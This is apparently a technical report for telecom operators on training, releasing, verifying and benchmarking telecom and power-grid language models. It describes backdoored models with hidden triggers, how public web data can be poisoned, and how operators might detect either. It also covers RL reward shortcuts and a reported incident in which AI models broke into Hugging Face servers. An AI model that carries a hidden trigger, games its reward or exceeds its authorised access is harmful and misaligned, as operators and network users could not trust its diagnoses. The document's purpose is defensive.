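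Reinforcement learning can't help with a question the model never gets right. In the training record, scores on such questions would stay at zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that knowledge is the bottleneck and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has to supply it first.

Other settings keep the training stable. The method stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than before the update, and stops lowering it once it is 20% lower. A small penalty keeps the model close to the SFT version. The original DAPO method has no such penalty, but Wang and colleagues found that adding one helped the model keep to the format of calculation, rules and answer.

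For multiple-choice questions, the software checks only the chosen option, a weakness in the reward that none of these settings fix. Random guessing on a question with four options would also produce two correct answers out of eight on average, and those lucky guesses would still get +1.73. Luck averages out over many questions, but the model will learn a shortcut that works more often than chance. The *TelecomGPT-R1* model card for the larger, 27-billion-parameter version lists such shortcuts as a problem its training was designed to address.

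### What reinforcement learning added

After SFT, TelecomGPT-R1-9B averaged 75.2% on seven telecom tests. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning with DAPO raised this to 82.1%:

| Test | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleLogs (fault diagnosis) | 42.0 | 51.0 | 75.0 |
| 3GPP-TSG (standards) | 71.0 | 70.0 | 79.0 |
| TeleMath (mathematics) | 68.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| srsRANBench (radio software) | 84.7 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
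| TeleQnA (general knowledge) | 83.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| ORANBench (open radio standards) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| TeleTables (tables in standards) | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Average | 75.2 | 77.2 | 82.1 |

Fault diagnosis accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The average score on the other six tests rose by only 2.6 points. Reinforcement learning therefore helped most where the model had a procedure to follow but often carried it out badly, and did little for tests that mainly require knowing a fact.

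Wang and colleagues attribute DAPO's lead over GRPO to the removal of groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. That is plausible for fault diagnosis, where the model had the most room to improve and DAPO's lead is largest. But GRPO finished a point ahead on mathematics, where the model was next weakest after SFT. DAPO also changed the limits on each update and how it averages over tokens, and Wang and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. They also give no scores for Qwen3.5-9B before SFT, so the table doesn't show how much knowledge SFT added.

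Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, provide the missing comparison for fault diagnosis. They created TeleLogs and trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on it, with SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both:

| Parameters | Untrained | SFT only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.3% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
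| 7 billion | 12.1% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 87.0% |
| 32 billion | 18.9% | 49.5% | 91.3% | 95.9% |

For the two smaller models, neither stage was much use without the other. The paper also gives 80.4% for the smallest model with both stages, which doesn't change this pattern. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing among the eight causes, so most of its rewarded attempts were probably lucky. The largest model could already reason well enough for reinforcement learning to work almost by itself. An operator that can only afford to run a small model should therefore put more effort into its worked examples.

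Sana and colleagues also changed the numbering of the causes and the order of the tables in the test. The largest model's score fell only from 95.9% to 93.2%, but the smallest model's fell from 87.6% to 75.9%, apparently because it had learned some of its answers from the layout of the question. Operators can easily repeat this test, and a large drop is a clear warning that a model relies on layout.

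When the list of causes is fixed, a model can identify the cause of a fault without writing any reasoning. *OTel LLM 8.3B Classification* (Tavakkoli, Diamos and colleagues, 2026) describes an OTel model adapted to sort drive-test data directly into fault categories. This suits a high volume of routine faults, but engineers get a label with no explanation to check, and developers have to retrain the model to add a category.

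### When poor examples look better

Wang and colleagues also tested lower-quality worked examples. For one version, they removed the reasoning and trained only on answers. For another, which they call BadCoT, a single teacher model wrote all the reasoning in one generic style, without the special methods for mathematics and faults.

| Examples used for SFT | Mathematics after SFT | Faults after SFT | Mathematics after DAPO | Faults after DAPO |
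|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 42.2 | 35.4 | – | – |
| Generic reasoning | 72.0 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Reasoning matched to the source | 68.0 | 42.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

After SFT, the model trained on generic reasoning scored higher on both tests, leading by 17 points on faults. After reinforcement learning, it scored lower on both and had become worse at mathematics, so a developer who chose a model by its scores after SFT would have chosen the one that ended up weaker.

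Wang and colleagues explain that the matched examples taught the model a structure of intermediate steps that reinforcement learning could improve, while the generic ones taught a shallow pattern that left no room for improvement. This fits the mathematics results, where the final gap is nearly ten points, but the gap in fault diagnosis is only about two points, which could easily be chance. The careful rule replay therefore had surprisingly little effect on the final diagnosis score, although it may still make the reasoning easier to check.

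The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of either improvement, because the better examples came from several teacher models and also used methods matched to each source. Wang and colleagues credit the result to both features. An operator would do well to run a short period of reinforcement learning on each candidate before choosing between them.

The 27-billion-parameter version used 158,915 examples, including roughly four times as many about faults, and averaged 89.6%. Model size, the amount of data and the mixture all changed together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

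### What these recipes leave untrained

After diagnosing the failed router card, the engineer still has to confirm that she has the right card, check what else depends on it, reset it, and see whether the sites come back online. If they don't, she has to undo the change or call for help. OTel's first models learned to answer questions from documents, and TelecomGPT-R1-9B learned to name the cause of a fault. AdaptKey's model was trained to write configuration files, but not to load them and deal with the result.

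OTel 2.0 trained on general examples of calling tools, but none involved telecom tools. Both versions of its model card warn users not to treat this training as evidence that the model is ready to operate a network. The later version adds that nobody has tested the model on methods of procedure, the step-by-step instructions that engineers follow for maintenance and repairs. It is therefore unknown whether the model would put commands in the right order, stop at checkpoints or roll back a change correctly.

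NVIDIA's guide comes closest, since its training examples include remote repairs and checks for recovery. The trained model chose the right close code for 19 of 21 test incidents, against 17 for the untrained one. A difference of two incidents could well be due to chance. More importantly, the test supplies tool results that were stored with each incident, so the model's actions don't change a network. A model that restarted a healthy router could still get full marks by choosing the right code.

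The obvious next step is reinforcement learning in a simulated network that responds to the model's actions, but the reward would need careful design. If the model gets a reward of 1 whenever the twelve sites come back, restarting the entire router scores the same as resetting the one card, even though it cuts off everyone else connected to the router. If all eight attempts restore the sites but three cause a second outage, every reward is 1, so DAPO discards the group and the model learns nothing about the outages. The reward has to subtract for service lost during the repair, for skipped checks, and for acting without permission. It should also give credit for handing the case to an engineer when there is too little evidence, much as OTel's training gives credit for declining to answer.

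Rare accidents would remain a problem even with a good reward. If a certain repair causes a serious outage once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will include an outage for the model to learn from. Developers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, provided they know what those conditions are. For conditions they don't know about, the operator needs limits outside the model, such as software that blocks a router from restarting while it is carrying traffic.

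## Releasing the weights, and checking weights someone else released

A developer can release a model by uploading a few files to Hugging Face, the website that hosts most open telecom and grid models. The repository for the 27-billion-parameter *TelecomGPT-R1* has eleven files, 54.7 GB in all. Two hold the weights, one is the model card, and the rest are mostly settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. These files are enough to run the model but not to repeat its training, because the repository doesn't include the 158,915 training examples or the training code.

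### What a useful release contains

Outside testers can do much more when developers release more than the final weights. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three numerical grid models, IBM's GENCO, Microsoft's GridSFM and LUMINA from the US government's Argonne laboratory, on conditions outside their training data. They created new test cases with each model's own data generator. GENCO's developers had also published versions fine-tuned on 1,000 to 250,000 solved cases, so Jolotia and Pareek could compare them to see how much more fine-tuning helped. On the original grid, results kept improving with more cases, but on the same grid with a line added, they stopped improving after 10,000.

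Developers of grid models can share their data more easily than telecom developers, because software can generate it. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) released 4 million solved cases on eight grids. *GRIDFM-DATAKIT-V1* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2025) describes their data generator, which makes about 200,000 AC-OPF cases for a 118-bus grid in 46 CPU-hours. The generator can also recheck the power balance and limits in a finished dataset, so users don't have to take the data on trust.

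A release should also state what the model is for. In GridSFM's model card, Microsoft Research rules out using the model for real-time operational decisions or in safety-critical settings. The MIT licence allows any use, so a utility that ran GridSFM in its control room would be ignoring the developer's warning but not breaching the licence.

| Release | Starting model | Weights | Training data | Licence |
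|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTel 1.0 | Gemma 3, Qwen 3, LFM2 and others | Public | Examples public, source documents left out | Apache 2.0, plus the starting model's terms |
| OTel 2.0 | Gemma 4 31B | Public, with weekly updates planned | Partly described | Apache 2.0 |
| AdaptKey Nemotron 30B | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano | Public | Public, but fewer rows than the card reports | NVIDIA Open Model License |
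| TelecomGPT-R1 27B | Qwen3.5 | Public | Described | Apache 2.0 |
| RF-GPT | Qwen2.5-VL | Khalifa University calls it open | Described, all synthetic | Confirm with the university |
| TSLAM-Mini-2B | Phi-4-mini | After giving contact details | Described in a few words | MIT |
| GENCO / GridFM | None | Public | Public, with the generator | Apache 2.0 |
| GridSFM-Open | None | Public | Built from public sources | MIT |
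| LUMINA-2M | None | Public | Public, from Google DeepMind | Apache 2.0 |

GENCO comes closest to a complete release, but users have to choose the right file because the same project also offers a small demonstration model trained on a single 14-bus grid. The demonstration model's card, *GridFM — PowerFlow Reconstruction*, says it is "not a large-grid production model".

The documentation elsewhere is uneven. Microsoft Research says GridSFM was trained on 200 grids, but the model card for the open version lists 54, perhaps because the larger version was trained on more. Hugging Face lists NetoAI's *TSLAM-Mini-2B* at about 4 billion parameters, though its name suggests 2 billion. For the RF-GPT model, which interprets pictures of radio signals, *RF-GPT* (2026) explains how the synthetic training data was made, and *RF-Analyzer* (2026) names the base model.

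### Terms inherited from the starting model

Most of these licences look permissive, but a telecom model usually inherits further terms from the model it was built on. AT&T releases the OTel models under Apache 2.0, but according to the Hugging Face card for the 4-billion-parameter model, users must also comply with the terms of Gemma 3, which it was built on. The 24-billion-parameter model was built on one by Liquid AI, whose 2025 licence made commercial use free only for companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue. Almost any network operator earns more than that and would need a separate agreement.

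Third-party directories can miss this. DEV.co lists another OTel model as having "no restrictions on use or resale", based only on its Apache 2.0 license.

AdaptKey releases its model under NVIDIA's licence, making clear that the terms carry over from the base model. An operator that passes the model on to a supplier must include the licence and a notice file with NVIDIA's wording. NVIDIA also publishes a separate open-model agreement, so the operator's lawyers should read the licence attached to the exact model AdaptKey started from.

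### Why OTel leaves out the source documents

Copyright is probably why AT&T did not release the standards and papers that OTel's examples are based on, although *OTel* mentions only "source-specific constraints". AT&T and its partners can license the questions and answers they wrote, but standards bodies and academic authors own the source documents. The GSMA owns its reference documents and published them in full.

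The separation is incomplete, because the datasets for training search models include passages alongside the questions. A company that wants to redistribute those datasets should check who holds the rights to the passages. It also can't build a useful document search from these datasets, so it has to get the current specifications from the standards bodies.

### What 16 million downloads measure

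*OTel* presents its 16 million downloads by 3 May 2026 as early evidence of "real-world validation". The total had passed 18 million by 23 June. Red Hat later reported nearly 30 million for the first generation and 5 million for OTel 2.0.

Hugging Face's download totals count requests for a model's files, not people or companies. A server that fetches the model at every restart adds to the total each time, and so does an automated test. Much of the OTel traffic looks automated. Mixpeek's *OTel-LLM-8.3B-IT* lists 1.3 million downloads a month for that model, or one every two seconds, but only one "like". The 4-billion-parameter model's page showed 188 downloads in a month.

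Download counts also don't indicate whether outsiders have tested a model. Jolotia and Pareek tested both Argonne's *LUMINA-2M*, which showed 21 downloads in a month, and GridSFM, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count.

Evidence of operational use would include a named operator, a task and a result on a live network. Red Hat describes a simulated proof of concept for OTel 2.0. Dell, which supplied servers for the project, acknowledges in TelecomTV's *OTel 2.0* that "models alone don't run networks" and that live deployment is harder.

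### Checking the files before loading them

An operator that wants OTel first has to find the right copy. AT&T's models are on the personal Hugging Face account of Farbod Tavakkoli, the project's lead author, rather than a company account. Another user has copied OTel 2.0 and its model card to a second account. The loading commands on the copy's page download from that second account, so an engineer who pastes them gets whatever that user uploaded. Nothing suggests that the copy is harmful, but following the link in *OTel* or starting from the GSMA's own Hugging Face page is safer.

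The operator should then compare each file's hash with the publisher's. A hash is a short string computed from the file that changes if any part of the file does. A match shows the download is intact, but an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account can replace both the file and the hash. A publisher can make this harder by printing the hashes in its paper or signing them with a key kept outside the account.

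Such an attack is a realistic worry. In early July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers and reached internal datasets and several service credentials (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face said it found no evidence of tampering with public models (OODA Loop, 2026). It replaced the affected credentials and advised users to change their access tokens (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). An operator can compare an older model's files with a copy from before the breach. OTel 2.0 has no such copy because AT&T published it on 23 July, after the breach (Computer Weekly, *AT&T unveils telco open AI model*).

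Loading a model can also run code, because some weight files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a campaign that hid malicious pickle files on Hugging Face and compressed them to get past a widely used scanner. The newer safetensors format stores numbers and labels but no instructions. Argonne offers LUMINA in both formats and recommends safetensors.

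The trust_remote_code setting creates a different risk because it lets Python files from the model's repository run on the operator's machine. AdaptKey's loading example turns it on, as do the examples for the 4-billion-parameter OTel model and the small GridFM model. Standard software already supports Gemma 3, so OTel users can probably leave the setting off. If a model needs the extra code, an engineer should read it, save the version she read, and first run it on a machine that cannot reach the internet or the operator's network.

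### Pinning a version and rerunning its tests

AT&T planned to update OTel 2.0's weights every week and warned early users that the first replacement would arrive within hours. Two engineers who download "OTel 2.0" a week apart may therefore have different models. AT&T advises users to pin a version by specifying the exact revision to load. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) similarly records both GridSFM's package version and the commit, which identifies a saved state of its code.

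A model's name is not enough to identify it. TelecomGPT-R1-9B scores 75.0% on fault diagnosis in the first *TelecomGPT-R1* paper and 87.5% in the later one. The weights, the questions or the grading could have changed between the two papers.

LUMINA went through five versions in nine weeks, according to Argonne's *LUMINA 2M*. Jolotia and Pareek describe it as trained only on intact grids, which fits the versions up to mid-July. From 31 July the training data also included grids with one component out of service, so the later versions may cope better with outages than Jolotia and Pareek's results suggest.

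The operator should store its own copy of the version it tests, because publishers can withdraw models. NetoAI offered TSLAM-15B in November 2025, but by May 2026 its Hugging Face page did not list the model. A hosted copy may also give slightly different answers from the original if the host compresses it, as Featherless AI does by serving OTel 2.0 in 8-bit form.

Rerunning the published tests is a good way to check whether the operator has the model the publisher tested. The GSMA supplies 16,866 questions and a program, Satellite, that runs them on the operator's machines. If the result is several points off the published score, the operator may have different weights or a different prompt, or the publisher may have used a more lenient method, as AdaptKey did with its retries. The 88.2% telecom score on TSLAM-Mini-2B's card comes from NetoAI's internal benchmark, so an operator can't reproduce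 it without NetoAI's questions.

### Hidden triggers

A tampered model can pass all of these checks. Someone with access to the weights or the training data can train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular device name. A tampered NOC model might diagnose router faults correctly but label every alarm as self-cleared when that name appears in a log.

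The attacker may not need access to the finished files, because part of OTel's training data came from public web pages. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a simple trigger. Making a model give a plausible wrong diagnosis is harder and might take more documents.

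Testing every possible trigger is impractical. If the trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion pairs, and testing them all at one per second would take 79 years. The GSMA's questions would include the right pair only by luck. Red Hat recommends Garak, an open-source scanner that runs known kinds of attack on a model, including attempts to bypass its safety limits. Garak is useful for finding weaknesses that other models share, but much less useful for finding a secret trigger.

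More targeted tests are more likely to reveal a problem. The operator can change the device names, site codes and dates in its own closed incidents and check whether the model's diagnoses change. It can also run the same incidents through the unmodified starting model and investigate any that only the telecom model gets wrong.

Models fine-tuned with LoRA allow another check. AdaptKey added matrices of rank 64 to some of Nemotron's weights. Subtracting the original weights from the released ones should therefore leave a difference of rank 64 or less in those matrices, apart from rounding, and nothing in the others. Anything else would mean the model had changed in a way the model card doesn't describe. But a trigger could easily fit within rank 64, and subtraction can't reveal one that was already in Nemotron. A model that passes all these tests could still contain a rare trigger, so its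 actions need the same outside limits as any other model's.

### When the starting model changes

OTel 2.0 does not improve when Google fixes or replaces Gemma 4, because it has its own copy of the weights. AT&T would have to repeat the training on the new version, and operators would have to repeat their tests. A LoRA adapter, the file of added matrices, doesn't transfer to the new version either, because training fitted it to one set of weights.

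The software that runs the model changes too. According to its model card, *TelecomGPT-R1* needs version 5.0 or later of the Transformers library, and version 0.19 or later of vLLM if it is served with vLLM. A security update to either could alter the model's answers or stop it from loading, but skipping the update leaves the server exposed. The operator can test the new set-up on its closed incidents while the old one stays in service, and switch only if the new one does no worse on any important type of fault.

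Someone also has to watch the publisher's page for warnings. Anyone can download OTel without registering, so AT&T has no complete list of users to notify if it finds a flaw. NetoAI requires contact details, which is a nuisance for users but gives the company such a list.

### Weighing the security arguments

Publishing a model's weights lets people with no stake in the result test it. Khalifa University overstates the benefit when it argues in TelecomGPT-R1's model card that operators can audit an open model "line-by-line" for compliance with telecom standards. The weights are 27 billion numbers, and nobody can read a 3GPP rule in them.

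Such testing has already been useful. When Jolotia and Pareek added one heavily loaded line to a 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's settings pushed nearby generators far past their reactive-power limits. The error in generation cost, which GridSFM's developers report, stayed at 1.1%, so a utility that relied on that figure would have missed the problem. Jolotia and Pareek could not have run these tests on two other grid models they list, because those models have no public weights.

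However, companies often hold back the versions that matter most to operators. GridSFM's Premier version handles grids of about 80,000 buses, twenty times the open version's limit, and Microsoft Research had not settled Premier's licence when it published the white paper in May. NetoAI directs companies that need production features to its commercial models. Tests of the open versions are weak evidence of how the held-back versions perform.

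The main argument against publishing the weights is that it can't be undone. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in OTel 2.0, AT&T can delete its own copy but not the ones on other accounts, hosting services and operators' servers. An attacker can also study a downloaded copy in private, for example to find log entries that mislead it, and then try them on an operator that runs the same weights. Keeping the weights secret would slow an attacker down but not stop him, because he could probe a paid model too. For a model trained on public standards, the benefit of outside testing probably outweighs this risk, since the weights contain little that he couldn't read in the standards.

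Releasing the weights is riskier once an operator has fine-tuned the model on its own tickets, because the model may partly memorise them. Someone with the weights can enter the start of a ticket, such as "All ports on card 3 down", and generate thousands of continuations with nobody to limit or record the attempts. They can also test guesses against the original model. If the fine-tuned model assigns a particular door code a much higher probability than the original does, the code was probably in the training data.

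An operator can estimate this risk before release by planting a few invented door codes in the training tickets and checking how easily the finished model reproduces them. If the model reproduces them, real details are at risk. A model that doesn't poses less risk, but a real code may appear in many more tickets than the planted ones, and a cleverer prompt might recover it. Unless the operator has a strong reason to share the model trained on tickets, it should keep that model in-house and publish only the version trained on public documents.

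## Testing knowledge, diagnosis and configuration with benchmarks

Once an operator has a copy of a model it trusts, it has to find out what the model can do. It usually does this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with stored answers and a scoring rule. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and good for ruling out weak models, but changing the scoring rule alone can change a score by a factor of two or more. The tests below cover only the model's written answers, not its actions on a simulated network.

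### The GSMA's seven tests, and a missing one

The GSMA's suite consists of seven tests. The sample questions here are invented illustrations of each format.

| Test | Questions | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA | 10,000 | Which function of a 5G core network registers a phone? | The AMF |
| 3GPP-TSG | 3,780 | Which 3GPP group is responsible for this passage on setting up a radio connection? | RAN2 |
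| TeleMath | 1,500 | A cell has 100 MHz of spectrum and carries 5 bits per second per hertz. What is its throughput in Mbps? | 500 |
| TeleLogs | 586 | Why did this phone's download speed fall below 600 Mbps? | One of eight causes |
| TeleTables | 500 | In this table of subcarrier spacings, which value belongs to setting 2? | 60 kHz |
| srsRANBench | 300 | Which part of this base station software decides which phone sends next? | The scheduler |
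| ORANBench | 200 | Which interface links a base station to the near-real-time controller? | E2 |

In every test except TeleMath, the model picks from a fixed set of answers, so it gets some points by guessing.

TelecomGPT-R1's averages come from the seven tests in the table, none of which requires a model to write a configuration. The GSMA's test for that, TeleYAML, was one of five in the October 2025 edition. GPT-5 scored 27.07 on TeleYAML, and its published average across the five tests was 65.6. Leaving out TeleYAML raises that average by about ten points, to 75.2.

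TeleYAML has 300 requests in plain language, and the model has to turn each into a configuration file in YAML, a simple text format. GSMA describes 100 of them as requests for slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. Suppose an engineer asks for a high-priority slice for a factory's robots, on the factory's data network, with at most 10 milliseconds of delay. A good answer might be:

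```yaml
slice:
  name: factory-robots
  type: 2
  max_delay_ms: 10
  data_network: factory
  priority: high
```

3GPP uses type 2 for low-latency slices and type 1 for ordinary mobile broadband. If the model writes type 1 for a low-latency slice, the file still has valid syntax and every necessary field, but it describes the wrong kind of slice. *Intent Translation for IoT* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, calls this the structural-semantic gap and recommends checking the meaning of a file after the model has written it.

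Most models scored between 25 and 30 on TeleYAML, whatever their size. The GSMA concludes that scale helps little when the output has to follow a rigid format. Another possible explanation is that the stored answers contain details, such as the name of the slice, that no model could guess from the request. Readers of the GSMA's article asked for the dataset and for the instructions given to the language model that graded the answers. Nobody has replied under the article, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

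### A TeleLogs case from measurements to cause

Sana and colleagues built TeleLogs by simulating a car that drives past base stations with a 5G phone, using the settings of real networks. In one published case, the download speed collapses for a few seconds and then recovers:

| Time | Serving cell | Signal strength (dBm) | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Speed (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:25:35 | 919 | −78.2 | 8.5 | 0.14 |
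| 10:25:36 | 919 | −82.2 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| 10:25:38 | 737 | −78.4 | 17.8 | 515 |
| 10:25:42 | 737 | −84.8 | 7.1 | 1,011 |

Simple checks rule out most of the eight causes:

- The car never went faster than 34 km/h, so speed (over 40 km/h) is not the cause.
- The phone got at least 160 resource blocks, the minimum in the question.
- It switched cells once, which is not frequent.
- It was about 20 metres from the mast, well under the limit of 1 km.
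- Cells 919 and 737 are on the same mast, which rules out interference from a cell elsewhere.
- Two cells interfere if their numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 30. Here the remainders are 19 and 17.

Two causes remain. Cell 919's antenna points 12 degrees downwards, but too much tilt weakens coverage far from the mast, and the car was close to it. That leaves "a neighbouring cell provides higher throughput", and the phone's throughput did rise once it switched to cell 737. The 32-billion-parameter model trained by Sana and colleagues gave this answer. In practice, an engineer would look at the thresholds that determine when a phone changes cells.

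The model's explanation is less convincing than its answer. The model attributes the collapse to weak coverage from cell 919, but that cell's signal was about as strong as the later signal from cell 737. At 10:25:42 the phone was downloading at over 1,000 Mbps with a weaker signal and more noise than during the collapse. The measurements don't show why cell 919 delivered almost no data. The answer still gets full marks because TeleLogs scores only the number of the cause. An operator that wants engineers to rely on a model's explanations therefore has to grade a sample of them too.

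### ZTE's TeleCom-Bench

*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond diagnosis, where TeleLogs ends, and tests whether a model can write the fix. The benchmark comes from researchers at ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, and has 22,678 items in 12 sets. Six sets, with 17,442 questions, test knowledge of telecom theory, 3GPP protocols and equipment manuals. The other six, with 5,236 items, cover the steps from an engineer's request to a solution. In one item, the model has to extract the place and time from a request to relieve busy cells near a metro entrance in the early morning.

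The items about handling requests come from software agents working on live commercial networks. ZTE kept an agent's run only if performance improved significantly without setting off an alarm, and senior engineers then reviewed it. The stored answers are therefore probably sound. But this selection also removed every problem the agents failed to solve, so the benchmark is probably easier than real work.

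These are the eight models' scores, in percent:

| Model | Recognising the request | Extracting details | Verifying the event | Choosing tools | Diagnosis | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 93.4 | 99.7 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 61.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 71.9 | 90.8 | 49.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.1 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 84.7 | 60.9 | 15.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 93.9 | 99.7 | 81.9 | 93.2 | 48.6 | 14.6 |
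| GLM-4.7 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 13.0 | 56.5 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.5 | 99.7 | 52.9 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 63.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.5 | 99.7 | 72.7 | 45.5 | 71.5 | 4.7 |

Every model recognised over 92% of requests. The models scored 27% to 71% on diagnosis but only 5% to 31% on producing a fix. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these models are competent at diagnosis but fail at the work of a field engineer.

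Some of the averages combine very different scores. Diagnosis covers two sets of questions, and Qwen3-235B scored 99.5% on one and 43.5% on the other. No model scored above 62% on the second set, which is about analysing alarms within one part of the network and is probably closer to the problem of the failed router card. Knowledge scores are also uneven. Seven of the eight models scored at least 80% on general telecom exam questions, but none scored above 56% on questions about 3GPP.

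Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Qwen3-235B's average score for fixes is given as 4.7%, but the detailed results show 0% in both English and Chinese. Doubao-pro's 62.0% on wireless networks leaves out its answers about faults, and including them would lower the score to 45.1%. Xiao and colleagues also link good tool use to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. They count Qwen3-235B, the worst at choosing tools, as a conventional model, but it is a mixture of experts and so counts against their explanation.

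Newer versions have replaced all eight models, so these scores can't be used to judge the current ones. A new run with a model such as Gemini 4 is needed to find out whether the gap between diagnosis and fixing has narrowed, and it should also use different scoring.

### Exact matching and valid fixes

TeleCom-Bench scores fixes by exact match, so an answer counts only if its format and content are the same as the stored answer's. This works well for extracting place names but less well for repairs, because a fault can have more than one good fix.

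Xiao and colleagues publish one example. A base station reports that a cell is out of service, and the model receives a list of 23 tools and a recommendation to run a clean-up command. The reference answer has three steps: run the command, check whether the alarm has cleared, and notify a person.

Several models proposed checking the alarm first, running the same clean-up, then checking again. Exact matching rejects all of these answers, though an engineer might well prefer them because many alarms clear by themselves. One model cited a rule in its instructions that called for the first check.

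Xiao and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the rejected answers as unstructured advice or invented commands, though some of the answers do have faults. One used a different variant of the clean-up command, and some left out the step of calling a person if the clean-up failed.

The paper doesn't report how many of the rejected fixes would have worked, but its figures allow a rough check. Doubao-pro scored 30.6 points lower on fixes than on diagnosis, and exact matching rejected 69.3% of its fixes, so the gap would disappear if 44% of the rejected fixes were valid. For Qwen3-235B, 70% would have to be valid.

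The results by language suggest that the format of answers affects scores a lot. All the non-zero scores for fixes are whole multiples of 1/223, so each language evidently had 223 questions. On that basis, Gemini 2.5 got 1 right in English and 99 in Chinese, while GLM-4.7 got 37 right in English and 6 in Chinese. Gemini's ability to repair base stations is unlikely to depend so heavily on language, so most of its English answers probably failed because of their wording or layout. Its Chinese score for fixes, 44.4%, is only about five points below its overall score for diagnosis.

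Exact matching could therefore explain nearly all of Gemini's gap. Doubao-pro's better language score is 34.5%, still 27 points below its diagnosis score, so some of the gap is probably real. A fix is also harder to match than a diagnosis because it has several steps rather than a single answer. If a model had an independent 67% chance of matching each of three steps, it would match all three only 30% of the time. The range of 5% to 31% is best read as a lower limit on how often these models could write a working fix.

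A better method is to run the answer. *CloudEval-YAML* (2024), a benchmark for cloud software, compares generated files with stored ones but also includes test scripts written by experts. Each script sets up the environment, applies the file and checks whether the system reaches the right state. For the factory slice, a script would accept any sensible name and any order of lines, and reject type 1. Experts must spend time writing these scripts, and the operator needs a simulated network to run them on.

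### Why AdaptKey's scores are so much higher

AdaptKey reports a TeleYAML score of 79.3 for its model and 62.5 for the Nemotron model it started from. The Nemotron model has only 30 billion parameters but appears to be more than twice as good as GPT-5, probably because of the scoring.

The GSMA and AdaptKey both used gpt-oss-120b as the judge but gave it different instructions. The GSMA had it rate correctness, completeness, fit with the request and quality of reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10. AdaptKey had it give 40% of the marks for valid structure and 60% for content, with partial credit based on the share of correct fields.

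The factory slice with the wrong type has valid syntax and four of its five fields correct, so it scores 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 out of 100 under AdaptKey's weights, even though the robots would be on the wrong kind of slice. A valid file with every value wrong would still score 40. If the judge applied the weights literally and every file was valid, a score of 62.5 would mean that 37.5% of the fields were correct, and a score of 79.3 would mean that 65.5% were.

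AdaptKey's scores also count the best of up to five attempts at a question. If a model has a chance p of being right on each independent attempt, its chance of being right at least once in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵:

| One attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 99.97% |

Retries can exaggerate or hide a difference between two models. If attempts were independent, a 10-point gap between 10% and 20% would grow to 26 points, while a 30-point gap between 50% and 80% would nearly vanish. The true effect is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, retries don't help it at all.

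AdaptKey tested both of its models the same way, with retries, and describes the result as a ceiling on what they can do. The 16.8-point improvement may well be real, but its size on a single attempt is unknown. An operator couldn't reach the ceiling in practice, because the decision to retry depends on a judge that has the correct answer, which operators don't have.

### Checking the judge

LLM judges are often the only practical way to grade long answers. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) is a good example of their use. It removes the multiple-choice options from three sets of 100 telecom questions so that a model can't find the answer by elimination. One set consists of 5G faults based on operational logs, and the model has to name the cause, the affected components and a remedy. The judges use the reference answer as a guide to meaning and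 accept different wording.

The judge has to recognise correct answers that differ from the reference, which takes some knowledge of telecom. The judge in both TeleYAML evaluations, gpt-oss-120b, scores 46% on TeleLogs and 37% on 3GPP-TSG in the January edition of the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. A model at that level can compare two lists of settings but is less likely to judge correctly whether an unusual setting would also work.

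Xiao and colleagues used three LLM judges to grade the open-ended questions in TeleCom-Bench by vote, and compared their grades with those of human experts. Agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. This is good agreement, but the questions tested telecom knowledge, and judges that grade such questions well may still grade repairs poorly.

An operator can check the judge's marks itself in a day. Two engineers grade 50 answers without seeing those marks, and the operator then compares the three sets. It should look especially at bad answers that the judge accepted, since these would otherwise count as successes.

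### How much of a score is luck

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27% on TeleLogs in January, on 100 questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is about 4.5 points. A different 100 questions of the same kind could easily have given 22% or 32%, and the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 36%. On all 586 questions, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

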